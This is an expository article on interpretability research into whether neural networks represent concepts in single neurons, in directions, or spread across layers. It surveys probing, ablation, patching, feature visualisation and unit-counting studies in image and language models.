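# Whether neural networks contain discrete concepts or abstractions spread across layers

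## What it means for a concept to have a place in a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the function does some task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody specifies which intermediate properties the network should learn to detect. Researchers still describe what happens inside trained networks using concepts, meaning categories or properties that people can name, such as "dog" or "written in French". Some think that "dog" has a place inside the network, which a researcher could find, measure and switch off. Others think it exists only as a pattern spread over so much of the network that it is a mistake to point to any one part.

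### Neurons, directions and the residual stream

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. A picture enters as a grid of colour values, passes through a stack of layers and comes out as a score for each possible label. Every layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it and passes the sum on if it is positive, or zero if it is not. On a given input, then, a neuron's output is a single number. (InceptionV1 in fact runs a copy of each neuron at every position in the picture. The copies share their weights, and researchers treat them as one neuron.)

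A layer's activation is the vector *h* = (*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) of its neurons' outputs. Each neuron is one axis of the space containing this vector. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that in a plain feedforward network, one layer's activation determines everything the later layers compute, which is why researchers often study a single layer at a time.

A direction is a fixed combination of the neurons in one layer. An activation's value along the direction *w* is the sum of each neuron's output multiplied by its weight: *w*·*h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, show why the difference between a neuron and a direction matters with a layer of two neurons, where a dog produces the activation (1, 0) and a car produces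 (0, 1). Each neuron has one meaning. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees makes the dog (0.71, 0.71) and the car (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now react to both things, so neither has a single meaning on its own. The rotation loses no information, because reading along the direction (0.71, 0.71) gives 1 for the dog and 0 for the car, as the first neuron did before.

Language models are built differently. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of its 32 layers computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. The attention part of each layer adds messages from earlier tokens, and neurons add the rest. McCormick (2025) stresses that the final vector is therefore the starting vector plus a weighted sum of all the messages and a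 weighted sum of the neurons' output vectors. For a text of 8,192 tokens, McCormick counts about eight million messages.

Asking which layer a concept is in means something different for Llama than for InceptionV1. A layer of InceptionV1 passes on only what it has computed itself. In Llama, whatever layer 5 adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a concept might "be in" layer 5 because that layer added it, or in layer 20 because the stream still contains it there.

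A feature is a variable that the network itself represents, whether or not people have a word for it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in InceptionV1, which they named high-low frequency detectors, that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Nobody had been looking for such neurons, but they are a sensible way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A network's ontology is the full set of features it uses to sort its inputs, and it may not match ours.

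### Three questions in one

A network could lack a discrete concept of a car in at least three different ways.

A representation of the car is local if it is a single neuron and distributed if it is a pattern over many neurons in the same layer. The rotated example shows that a distributed representation can still be a single direction, and so have a definite place even though that place is not a neuron.

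A concept's place also involves depth, since one layer might hold the feature or it might be spread across several layers that build or carry it together. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, cites indirect evidence that features are spread across layers, from experiments that reuse parts of a trained network for a new task. Freezing only some of a run of consecutive middle layers and retraining the others gave worse results than freezing the whole run, probably because the layers had come to depend on each other, so that no single one held the relevant features in usable form.

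A feature may be either on or off, or it may take any value in between, so that an input can be somewhat French.

The same concept can be local in one layer of a network and distributed in the next. In a fairly late layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a single neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron. It represents cars as a pattern over several neurons that seem to respond mainly to other things, largely dogs.

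Curve detectors, from an earlier layer of the same network, show that a feature can have an exact location and still respond by degrees. Each is a single neuron tuned to curves at one angle. When Olah and colleagues rotated the pictures that excited one of these neurons, its response faded gradually, and the neuron tuned to the neighbouring angle responded more strongly.

### Grandmother cells and patterns

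The quarrel is older than deep learning. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told students a made-up story about a neurosurgeon who finds the brain cells that respond only to a patient's mother, in whatever pose or medium she appears, and cuts them out. This cures the patient of an obsession with her, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells. The name stuck, mostly as a label for a theory that nobody wanted to be caught believing. (Lettvin's surgeon had to remove several thousand cells, so even the joke did not need one cell per concept.)

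The idea seemed less far-fetched in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and others recorded from single cells in the brains of epilepsy patients. Some cells fired for particular celebrities, and one responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. The researchers did not claim to have found grandmother cells, because they had not shown that only this cell responded to Berry or that it responded to no other face. They took the result as evidence of sparse coding, in which only a few cells respond to any one thing.

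*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard account of distributed representation, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. A pattern that is not active does not exist anywhere in the network. The connections can recreate it, but each connection helps store many patterns, so the memory of one item has no particular location.

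Part of their case was efficiency. Suppose a set of units has to record the position of a dot on a plane. If each unit has its own small zone and the zones do not overlap, the number of positions that *n* units can distinguish along a line grows only as the square root of *n*. If each unit instead has a large circular zone that overlaps many others, the set of active units changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and larger zones create more edges to cross. In *k* dimensions the accuracy is proportional to *n*·*r*ᵏ⁻¹, where *r* is the radius of the zones. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone gives a less precise position. The method fails when many dots are present at once, because their patterns of active units merge.

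The other argument was about generalisation. If similar things have similar patterns, then learning that chimpanzees like onions automatically raises the probability the network assigns to gorillas liking them. A local scheme needs extra machinery for this. It also needs an all-or-nothing decision about when to set aside a unit for a new concept, whereas one pattern can gradually become two related ones. Hinton and colleagues concluded that concepts, seen as stable patterns, are "much less discrete in character". They are graded in a stronger sense than a curve detector whose response fades gradually, because the number of concepts is itself a little vague.

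They thought, however, that different modules would handle different kinds of content, and that each module would represent its content as patterns spread across its neurons. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) splits the older term "distributed representation" into composition, in which several features together describe an input, and superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

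### Who believes what now

The best-known modern case that concepts have places in a network comes from the research programme of Olah and colleagues. In 2020 they made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits, small sub-networks that a person can read as algorithms; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, they came to think that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, is understandable. They also reported exceptions, such as a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

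It matters a good deal how common the exceptions are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it would be very convenient if individual neurons corresponded to cleanly interpretable features. In an ideal classifier, for example, one neuron would fire only for red and another only for a left-facing curve. According to Bau, their longer-term aim is to list every feature of a model, in the hope of ruling out behaviour such as deliberate deception. If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could make this list by going through the neurons.

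Critics who deny that concepts have places in a network at all argue from how training works. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error. This leaves traces of the world in the network, but nothing in the procedure favors gathering a trace in one spot, whether among the weights or the activations. These critics therefore consider it nearly hopeless to study either, and prefer to study how the training data shape what the network does.

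The argument seems stronger for weights than for activations. Suppose that a language model has to work out whether a text is in French. The answer affects the next word, the spelling, the position of adjectives and the likely setting of the story. This creates some pressure to compute the answer once and reuse it, rather than keep a separate and partial copy for each purpose. How strong that pressure is in a large network, which has room for many copies, is an empirical question. "One spot" is also ambiguous, because an imprint that doesn't line up with any neuron or layer might still be compact in some other description of the same computation that nobody has found yet.

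The philosopher Timo Freiesleben is sceptical in a more limited way. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he accepts that networks may learn human concepts, along with others that humans do not use, but finds the evidence that single units represent them very weak. He counts Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of the single-unit view. That is a little unfair, since their stated claim is about directions and their own car example shows a feature that does not stay in one neuron. Someone could accept everything Freiesleben says about units and still believe that concepts have places. The real disagreement with Olah's programme comes from critics who expect no concentration anywhere.

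### Four tests, from weak to strong

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to try to settle such a dispute, and much of the confusion comes from using weak evidence to support a strong claim.

**The concept can be read out.** The usual method is to collect inputs with and without the concept, record one layer's activation on each, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone which group an input belongs to. A linear probe also supplies a direction, perpendicular to the flat boundary it draws between the groups. For a property that varies by degree, Shi and colleagues score a readout as *R*² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the property). A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

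A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The pixels of a photograph also contain the information that it shows a dog, and a good enough probe could extract it. The information may also be present when a probe fails, because a linear probe can miss what a nonlinear one would find.

**A unit responds to the concept and to little else.** A unit can be a neuron or a direction. To test curve detectors, Olah and colleagues collected the photographs that most excited each neuron and drew artificial curves with varying angles, bends and backgrounds. Each neuron responded to curves near its own angle and only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. Varied tests like these help reveal polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things but can look selective if tested on only one of them. People less often check whether other units also respond to the concept. Freiesleben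 notes that a standard matching method linked as many as 37 units to "airplane" in one widely used image network. The method counted a match when the area where a unit was active and the area people had marked as the concept overlapped by as little as 4 percent of their combined area.

**Changing the unit changes behaviour as the concept predicts.** Probing and selectivity only involve observation, and a network might encode "airplane" well but never use it. Freiesleben therefore says that a part of a model represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

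To ablate a neuron, a researcher sets its output to zero, or to its average value, and runs the network again. To ablate a direction *w* of length 1, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it, replacing *h* by *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*. If the direction stands for dogs, the network should get worse at recognizing dogs and stay about as good at recognizing cars. A general decline would show only that the ablation damaged the network. No decline at all is also hard to interpret, because other units may do the same job, so removing one of 37 airplane units, for example, is unlikely to have much effect.

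In patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and saves the activations from the second run. The researcher then reruns the sentence about France, replacing the activation at one chosen layer and token with the saved one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the activation at that spot carried the information about which country the sentence was about. Patching avoids one drawback of ablation, which can push a layer into a state that never occurs in normal use. Patching can also target a single direction *w* instead of a whole layer. Replacing the original activation *h* with *h* + (*w*·*h*′ − *w*·*h*)*w*, where *h*′ is the saved activation, changes *h* only along *w*.

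**Many later computations use the same unit.** Suppose patching turns Paris into Rome. The model might still represent the country separately for capitals, languages and currencies, and the experiment would have changed only the first representation. A concept has a place in the fullest sense when different computations use the same unit, so that changing it changes all their results consistently. Curve detectors come close. Neurons in the next layer that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces all take input from them, with weights that make sense for each shape. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of the originals, and it behaved much like them, which is good evidence that they understood the mechanism. However, curves are a low-level feature, so these results don't establish that "dog" or "French" works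 the same way.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer, six-level scale. A readable feature sits near the bottom, and ablation counts towards the fifth level. The sixth requires an account of the features to predict the results of interventions it wasn't fitted to. They warn that meeting one level does not necessarily mean meeting those below it. The same is true of the four tests here. For example, a polysemantic neuron can fail the selectivity test even though removing it has a large effect.

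### The trouble with calling a unit "airplane"

For all four tests, a person must first name the concept. Räz, a philosopher of science, discusses a network that learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars. Researchers reported that it had developed an airplane detector in the process. They compared the region of each picture that activated a unit with the regions that a separate image-labelling program marked as "airplane", "grass" and so on.

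One problem is that the labelling program can choose only from a fixed list of concepts. If the unit's real feature is not on the list, the program will still return the entry that fits best. Philosophers call this the argument from a bad lot: the best available explanation may be false if the true one is not among the candidates. Having people look at the pictures instead raises a different problem, which Räz takes from W. V. O. Quine's work on the indeterminacy of reference. The same patch of an image fits many descriptions, so where we see an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

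Probes have the same problem, because the researcher defines the concept by a set of examples, and a finite set of examples always fits more than one concept. Freiesleben observes that if the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the probe's direction may stand for orange rather than for basketballs. He also suspects that people looking into networks are biased towards finding concepts they already have, especially in dreamlike images that are open to interpretation.

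To make naming more reliable, Räz proposes checking one method against others that fail for different reasons, and making artificial data in which the intermediate concepts are also labeled. An obvious test for the airplane unit would be a picture of a shiny barred tube without an airplane.

The warning concerns the names researchers give to units. A unit with the wrong name still has a place in the network. If removing it changes the network's answers in a consistent way and several later computations draw on it, it is a real feature that the researcher has misnamed. This mistake can be very hard to notice. If every shiny tube in the test pictures belongs to an airplane, a tube detector will pass for an airplane detector on all four tests.

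## Pictures of what image neurons respond to

Before calling a neuron an airplane detector or a tube detector, a researcher needs some idea of what activates it. This is easier with image classifiers than with most networks because people can look at the inputs. One method is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that produce the highest output at the chosen neuron. The other, feature visualisation, is to compute an artificial picture that maximises the neuron's output. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trace feature visualisation back to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. They call such methods the foundation of what researchers know about the insides of networks, but argue that the pictures are unreliable.

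### From noise to a picture

Feature visualisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed and changes the input picture to raise a neuron's output. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise and run it through InceptionV1. They compute the gradient of the neuron's output with respect to the input, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. They then move all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the output and repeat the process with the new picture, 2,560 times for most of their pictures.

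Done naively, this produces a mess. The neuron responds very strongly to a picture full of fine, meaningless speckle that no photograph would contain. Nobody fully understands why, though part of the cause seems to be the layers that shrink the picture by skipping positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. The usual cure is a penalty *R*(*x*) that is large for unnatural pictures. The search is then for

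*x̂* = argmaxₓ [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)],

where *a*(*x*) is the neuron's output on the picture *x*, and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Each step replaces *x* by *x* + *η*∇ₓ[*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)], where *η* is a small step size. A simple *R* adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, so that speckle costs a lot and smooth areas cost nothing.

Many pictures excite any given neuron, so the choice of penalty strongly affects which one the search produces. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes speckle, but it also discourages real edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mostly on shifting the picture by a few pixels, rotating it by up to five degrees and rescaling it by up to five percent before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. Other researchers have searched only among pictures that a second network, trained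 to imitate photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic results, but it is unclear whether details such as fur come from the neuron or from the generator. Räz adds that the search can stop at a local optimum, a picture that no small change improves even though a very different picture would excite the neuron more.

Photographs avoid these problems, but they can leave it unclear which part of the image a neuron responds to. If the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly all show airplanes against the sky, it could be responding to the airplane or the sky. An optimised picture should include the sky only if the sky raises the neuron's output. But optimisation usually gives a single extreme example, whereas a collection of photographs contains many different ones, including some that activate the neuron only moderately.

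The two methods work best together. For one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, the computed picture had eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then computed several pictures at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges curving upward. All the pictures seemed to share the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the neuron supported this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

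### From edges to people's names

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's pictures grow more complex in the deeper layers of InceptionV1. They show edges for the earliest layers, followed by textures, patterns, parts of objects, and finally whole objects. One neuron near the end responds to several kinds of balls that look quite different from each other. This fits the common view that a network builds its concepts step by step, but the pictures don't establish that the later features are made from the earlier ones.

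The curve detectors come early in this sequence. Their pictures show curves, but the main evidence that they detect curves comes from later tests with artificial curves and hand-set weights. Researchers have studied few other neurons nearly as closely.

Some neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, respond to a concept in photographs, drawings and written text. Goh and colleagues found them in 2021, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recount in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. One was a "Halle Berry" neuron, much like the cell that Quian Quiroga and Fried's team had found in a human brain. A photograph of a person, a drawing of her and her written name have almost no shapes or textures in common, so it is hard to explain such a neuron by a low-level property that happens to accompany the concept, as a shiny tube accompanies an airplane.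 This is probably the strongest evidence that pictures alone can provide for a neuron that stands for a nameable concept. The neuron may still respond to other things as well, and Räz notes that Goh and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons.

### Counting the units that match a concept

Striking examples don't tell us how common such neurons are. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with a score that a computer can calculate for every unit in a network. They assembled photographs in which people had already marked the regions belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit they found the output level that it exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions, and marked the region *M* where it exceeds that level. If *L* is the region that people labelled with a concept, the unit's score for the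 concept is

|*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|,

the overlap as a share of the combined area, totalled over the collection. A unit counts as a detector if its best score passes the 4 percent threshold that Freiesleben mentions.

They mainly studied AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, here trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, also reports a count based on human judgments. Raters wrote short descriptions of the image patches that most strongly activated each unit, and raters then judged whether the chosen description was valid. The table gives the number of units in each layer whose description passed.

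| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

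Nearly all the describable units in the first layer respond to colours or textures, while more than half of those in the fifth and last layer respond to objects. People could describe about three quarters of all the units in that last layer, which is a large share for a network that wasn't trained to detect objects.

For the describable units, raters accepted 37 percent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 percent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 percent of the human descriptions. The automatic labels did worse partly because the list of concepts had too few colours and textures to describe the first layer well.

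In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They counted how many different concepts had at least one matching unit. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched only 28 kinds of object but slightly more parts (25).

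Räz questioned the airplane unit in this network, which was never trained with "airplane" as a label. The unit's overlap with marked airplanes is only 9 percent. However, when Bau, Zhu and colleagues used this unit's peak output alone to separate airplanes from other objects in a different collection of photographs, they got 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Overlap scores are low partly because the unit's region always covers 1 percent of all positions in this version of the method, so a concept that fills a tenth of them cannot score above 10 percent, however good the unit is. The test on new photographs is much better evidence than the overlap score, though it doesn't entirely rule out the possibility that the unit responds to shiny tubes rather than airplanes.

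### Is there anything special about a neuron?

Neurons may match recognisable concepts only because most directions in a layer do, in which case these results would not be specific to neurons. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons seemed just as meaningful as single ones.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the fifth layer of AlexNet. As with the dog and car neurons turned by 45 degrees, the rotation loses no information, yet the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above on the outputs of a rotated layer, accuracy reached 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent without the rotation. So the network can be about as accurate without concepts lining up with neurons, even though training had lined many of them up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert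 thought random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than neurons did.

How well concepts line up with neurons depends on details of training that have little to do with the concepts. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's outputs during training. Its accuracy was 50.5 percent instead of 50.0, but it had considerably fewer concept detectors. They suspect batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. Tripling the number of units in the fifth layer produced many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy, though widening the layer further added little.

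The training task also affects which detectors a network has, and this effect is easier to explain. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. But when two networks classify scenes equally well and only one has a separate unit for some object, having the concept doesn't seem to require a separate unit.

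### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

The pictures used as evidence that single neurons represent concepts also included counterexamples. *Feature Visualization* shows that one neuron in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. This seems to be the cat-and-car neuron that Olah and colleagues later described slightly differently. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding networks.

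Network Dissection tends to miss such cases because it gives each unit only its best-scoring label. A unit that responded equally to cats and cars would be counted under only one of them. In a version of InceptionV1 trained on scenes, one of the two best-scoring airplane units also responds to white ellipsoids, and one of the two best-scoring dog units also responds to horses. Bau and colleagues call these generalisations of a concept. That seems fair for dogs and horses, which are both four-legged animals, but the response to white ellipsoids seems closer to Räz's shiny tube case.

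More recent work studies vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined 24,576 units in a transformer version of CLIP in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*. They made 500 simple images containing five shapes in six colours and five positions. For each unit, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 properties occurred. The unit's entropy is −Σ *aᵢ* log *aᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is property *i*'s share of the total count. It is low when a few properties dominate.

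Many of even the most selective units responded to several properties. One responded to circles, squares and the colour pink, another to circles, pentagons and objects in the middle of the picture. The more units two properties shared, the closer together they lay in the model's output and the more often the model confused them, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe the correlation as weak.

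There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, a unit that responds to circles and squares but not triangles might have a single meaning that isn't among the 16 properties, such as being about as wide at the top as at the bottom. Second, they recorded the last linear step of each block, whose outputs go straight into the residual stream. No nonlinear function, such as a cut-off at zero, acts on each of these units separately, so there is less reason than in InceptionV1 to expect individual units to match concepts.

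### Pictures that come apart from behaviour

A picture computed from noise may reveal nothing about how a neuron handles photographs, although all of the above assumes that it does. To show this, Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that the visualisations of its last layer showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network still classified photographs almost exactly as before, with its accuracy falling from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly identical pictures without any change in accuracy.

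These are deliberate manipulations by someone with full access to the network, and they don't imply that ordinary networks are like this. But they matter to anyone who hopes to audit a company's model by looking at such pictures. They also show that a picture can't establish how a unit normally behaves without further evidence linking the two.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They used units in the last layer, each of which has a known class, such as "cat". They fed the computed cat picture back into the network and compared its activations in each layer with those of real cat photographs. A score of 1 means that the picture is as similar to cat photographs as cat photographs are to each other, and 0 means that it is only as similar to them as photographs of another class are. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose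 only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which may go a little too far. They concede that some difference in the early layers is to be expected, because a computed picture has odd colours and no ordinary background. But the score is also low in middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should look like a cat. The cat unit's picture therefore does show something that excites the unit, but it excites the unit by a route through the network that photographs of cats mostly don't take.

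They also prove a more general limit. Suppose someone knows the pictures that excite a unit most and least, and the unit's output on each, *f*ₘₐₓ and *f*ₘᵢₙ. Guessing the midpoint for every other picture gives an error of at most (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2, and no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any method and any unit, there is another unit with the same two extreme pictures and outputs on which the method errs by at least that much for some picture. No method can even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the output is nearer *f*ₘₐₓ or *f*ₘᵢₙ.

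The theorem covers the worst case. Real networks might be far from that case, and then the pictures could be useful in practice, though without any guarantee.

### How well people predict a neuron

To measure how useful these pictures are in practice, researchers can test whether people who have seen them can predict what the neuron will do. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, did this for 767 units in nine image classifiers, with more than 1,900 participants. Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly excite a unit and nine that hardly excite it, either photographs or computed pictures. They then had to choose which of two new photographs excites the unit more, a task where guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

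People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time when the examples were photographs. Computed pictures helped less for every network the researchers tested. Borowski and colleagues had already found this in 2021 for InceptionV1, the network originally used to showcase feature visualisation. A related experiment that year asked people to predict how a unit's output would change when a patch of the photograph was covered. This is closer to asking what causes the response, which computed pictures are supposed to be good at showing. According to Colin and colleagues, the computed pictures did help, but not significantly more than other kinds of example.

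The task behind the 80 percent figure was easy, because the two photographs to choose between were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of each unit's outputs, which is still very high. Performance dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and came close to guessing when they were computed pictures. It fell further at the 95th percentile.

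Zimmermann and colleagues found that a unit's outputs over the collection form a single hump that tapers off smoothly, with no separate group of strong responses. They therefore saw no sign that the harder photographs belong to a different kind of response, which the examples never illustrated. The single hump is also weak evidence against features being either on or off, because a unit that switched on only for airplanes should produce two groups of outputs, one for pictures with airplanes and one for the rest. If airplanes were rare enough in the collection, though, their group could be too small to notice.

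Zimmermann and colleagues had hoped that neurons in bigger networks would be easier to interpret, because features have to share units less when a layer has more of them. They found no improvement between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, or between one million and 400 million training images. The newest designs they tested, including a vision transformer, did slightly worse than InceptionV1. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't settle what happens at much larger sizes. But it doesn't support the idea that networks develop one neuron per concept as soon as they have enough neurons.

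### Neurons against learned directions

If neurons are only moderately predictable, some other direction in the same layer may be more so. Random directions were less predictable than neurons in the rotation experiment. Colin and colleagues instead learned directions from the activations and tested them on people in much the same way.

They used 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and wrote the layer's activations as a matrix *A*, with one row per photograph. They then approximated *A* by a product *ZD*ᵀ, where *Z* and *D* have no negative entries. The ten columns of *D* are directions, and each row of *Z* lists how much of each direction one photograph contains. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. If a neuron was polysemantic, responding strongly to both cats and cars for example,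 this procedure might give the cats and the cars separate directions.

In the first experiment, participants chose the right photograph 83.5 percent of the time for learned directions and 78.8 percent for neurons. But Colin and colleagues noticed that people could often succeed without understanding the unit. For example, if all the photographs that barely activate a unit show monkeys, participants can answer correctly by choosing the photograph without a monkey. In a second experiment, they therefore matched the subjects of the strongly and weakly activating example photographs as closely as possible, and the gap widened to 85.1 percent for learned directions and 76.2 percent for neurons. A third experiment, which combined photographs with computed pictures, gave 80.0 percent for learned directions and 74.1 percent for neurons. In all three experiments, the advantage of learned directions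 grew with layer depth.

The difference seems real, but its meaning is less clear. Colin and colleagues say that the task measures how visually coherent a set of pictures is, which is only a rough proxy for understanding a feature, and that their control for subject matter was only partly successful. The comparison is also a little uneven because the neurons were picked more or less at random, while the directions were fitted to groups of photographs. A typical neuron is easier to make sense of than a random direction and harder than a well-chosen one, as one would expect if features corresponded to specific directions that only sometimes coincide with neurons.

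They also report that setting a learned direction to zero lowers the network's score for a photograph more than setting a neuron to zero does, except in the first of the network's four blocks. A direction can combine the outputs of many neurons, so removing it may remove more of the activation, and this probably affects the comparison.

None of the pictures provides evidence about what the network uses. The formula for a computed picture contains the neuron's output and a penalty, and the overlap score compares the neuron's output with a label, so neither takes the later layers into account. A unit could have a perfect airplane picture even if all its connections to the next layer were zero. Bau and colleagues also found several airplane units in VGG-16, and a picture of one would not reveal the others. Finding out whether the network needs a particular airplane unit to recognise a hangar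 requires switching that unit off.

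## What image classifiers rely on when neurons are removed or images scrambled

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off units in three networks, one at a time, to find out whether the ones with the clearest meanings matter most. The largest network was a 50-layer classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They scored each unit by how strongly it favours one class:

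selectivity = (*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ),

where *μ*ₘₐₓ is the unit's average output on the class that excites it most, and *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ is its average output on all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

Removing selective units did no more damage than removing other units and, if anything, did less. In a network trained on ten classes of small pictures, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Batch normalisation, which had reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet, also reduced selectivity here. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or computing the pictures that excite them most, may be misleading.

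But a class is only one kind of concept. A curve detector would score close to 0 for class selectivity, because most classes contain curves, and removing the detector could hurt many classes at once. A network built from shared, localized features could therefore produce this result. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features other than classes.

### Damage to particular classes

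Average accuracy is also a poor way to detect a specialised unit. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 scene types. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. If every class has the same number of test images, a 23-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points.

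For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. That figure slightly overstates the effect, because the worst of 365 changes will look bad even if some of them are due to chance. The match between the damaged classes and what the unit responds to is more convincing. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. The two studies are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues also found that selectivity poorly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy, although removing more selective units does more damage to the worst-hit class.

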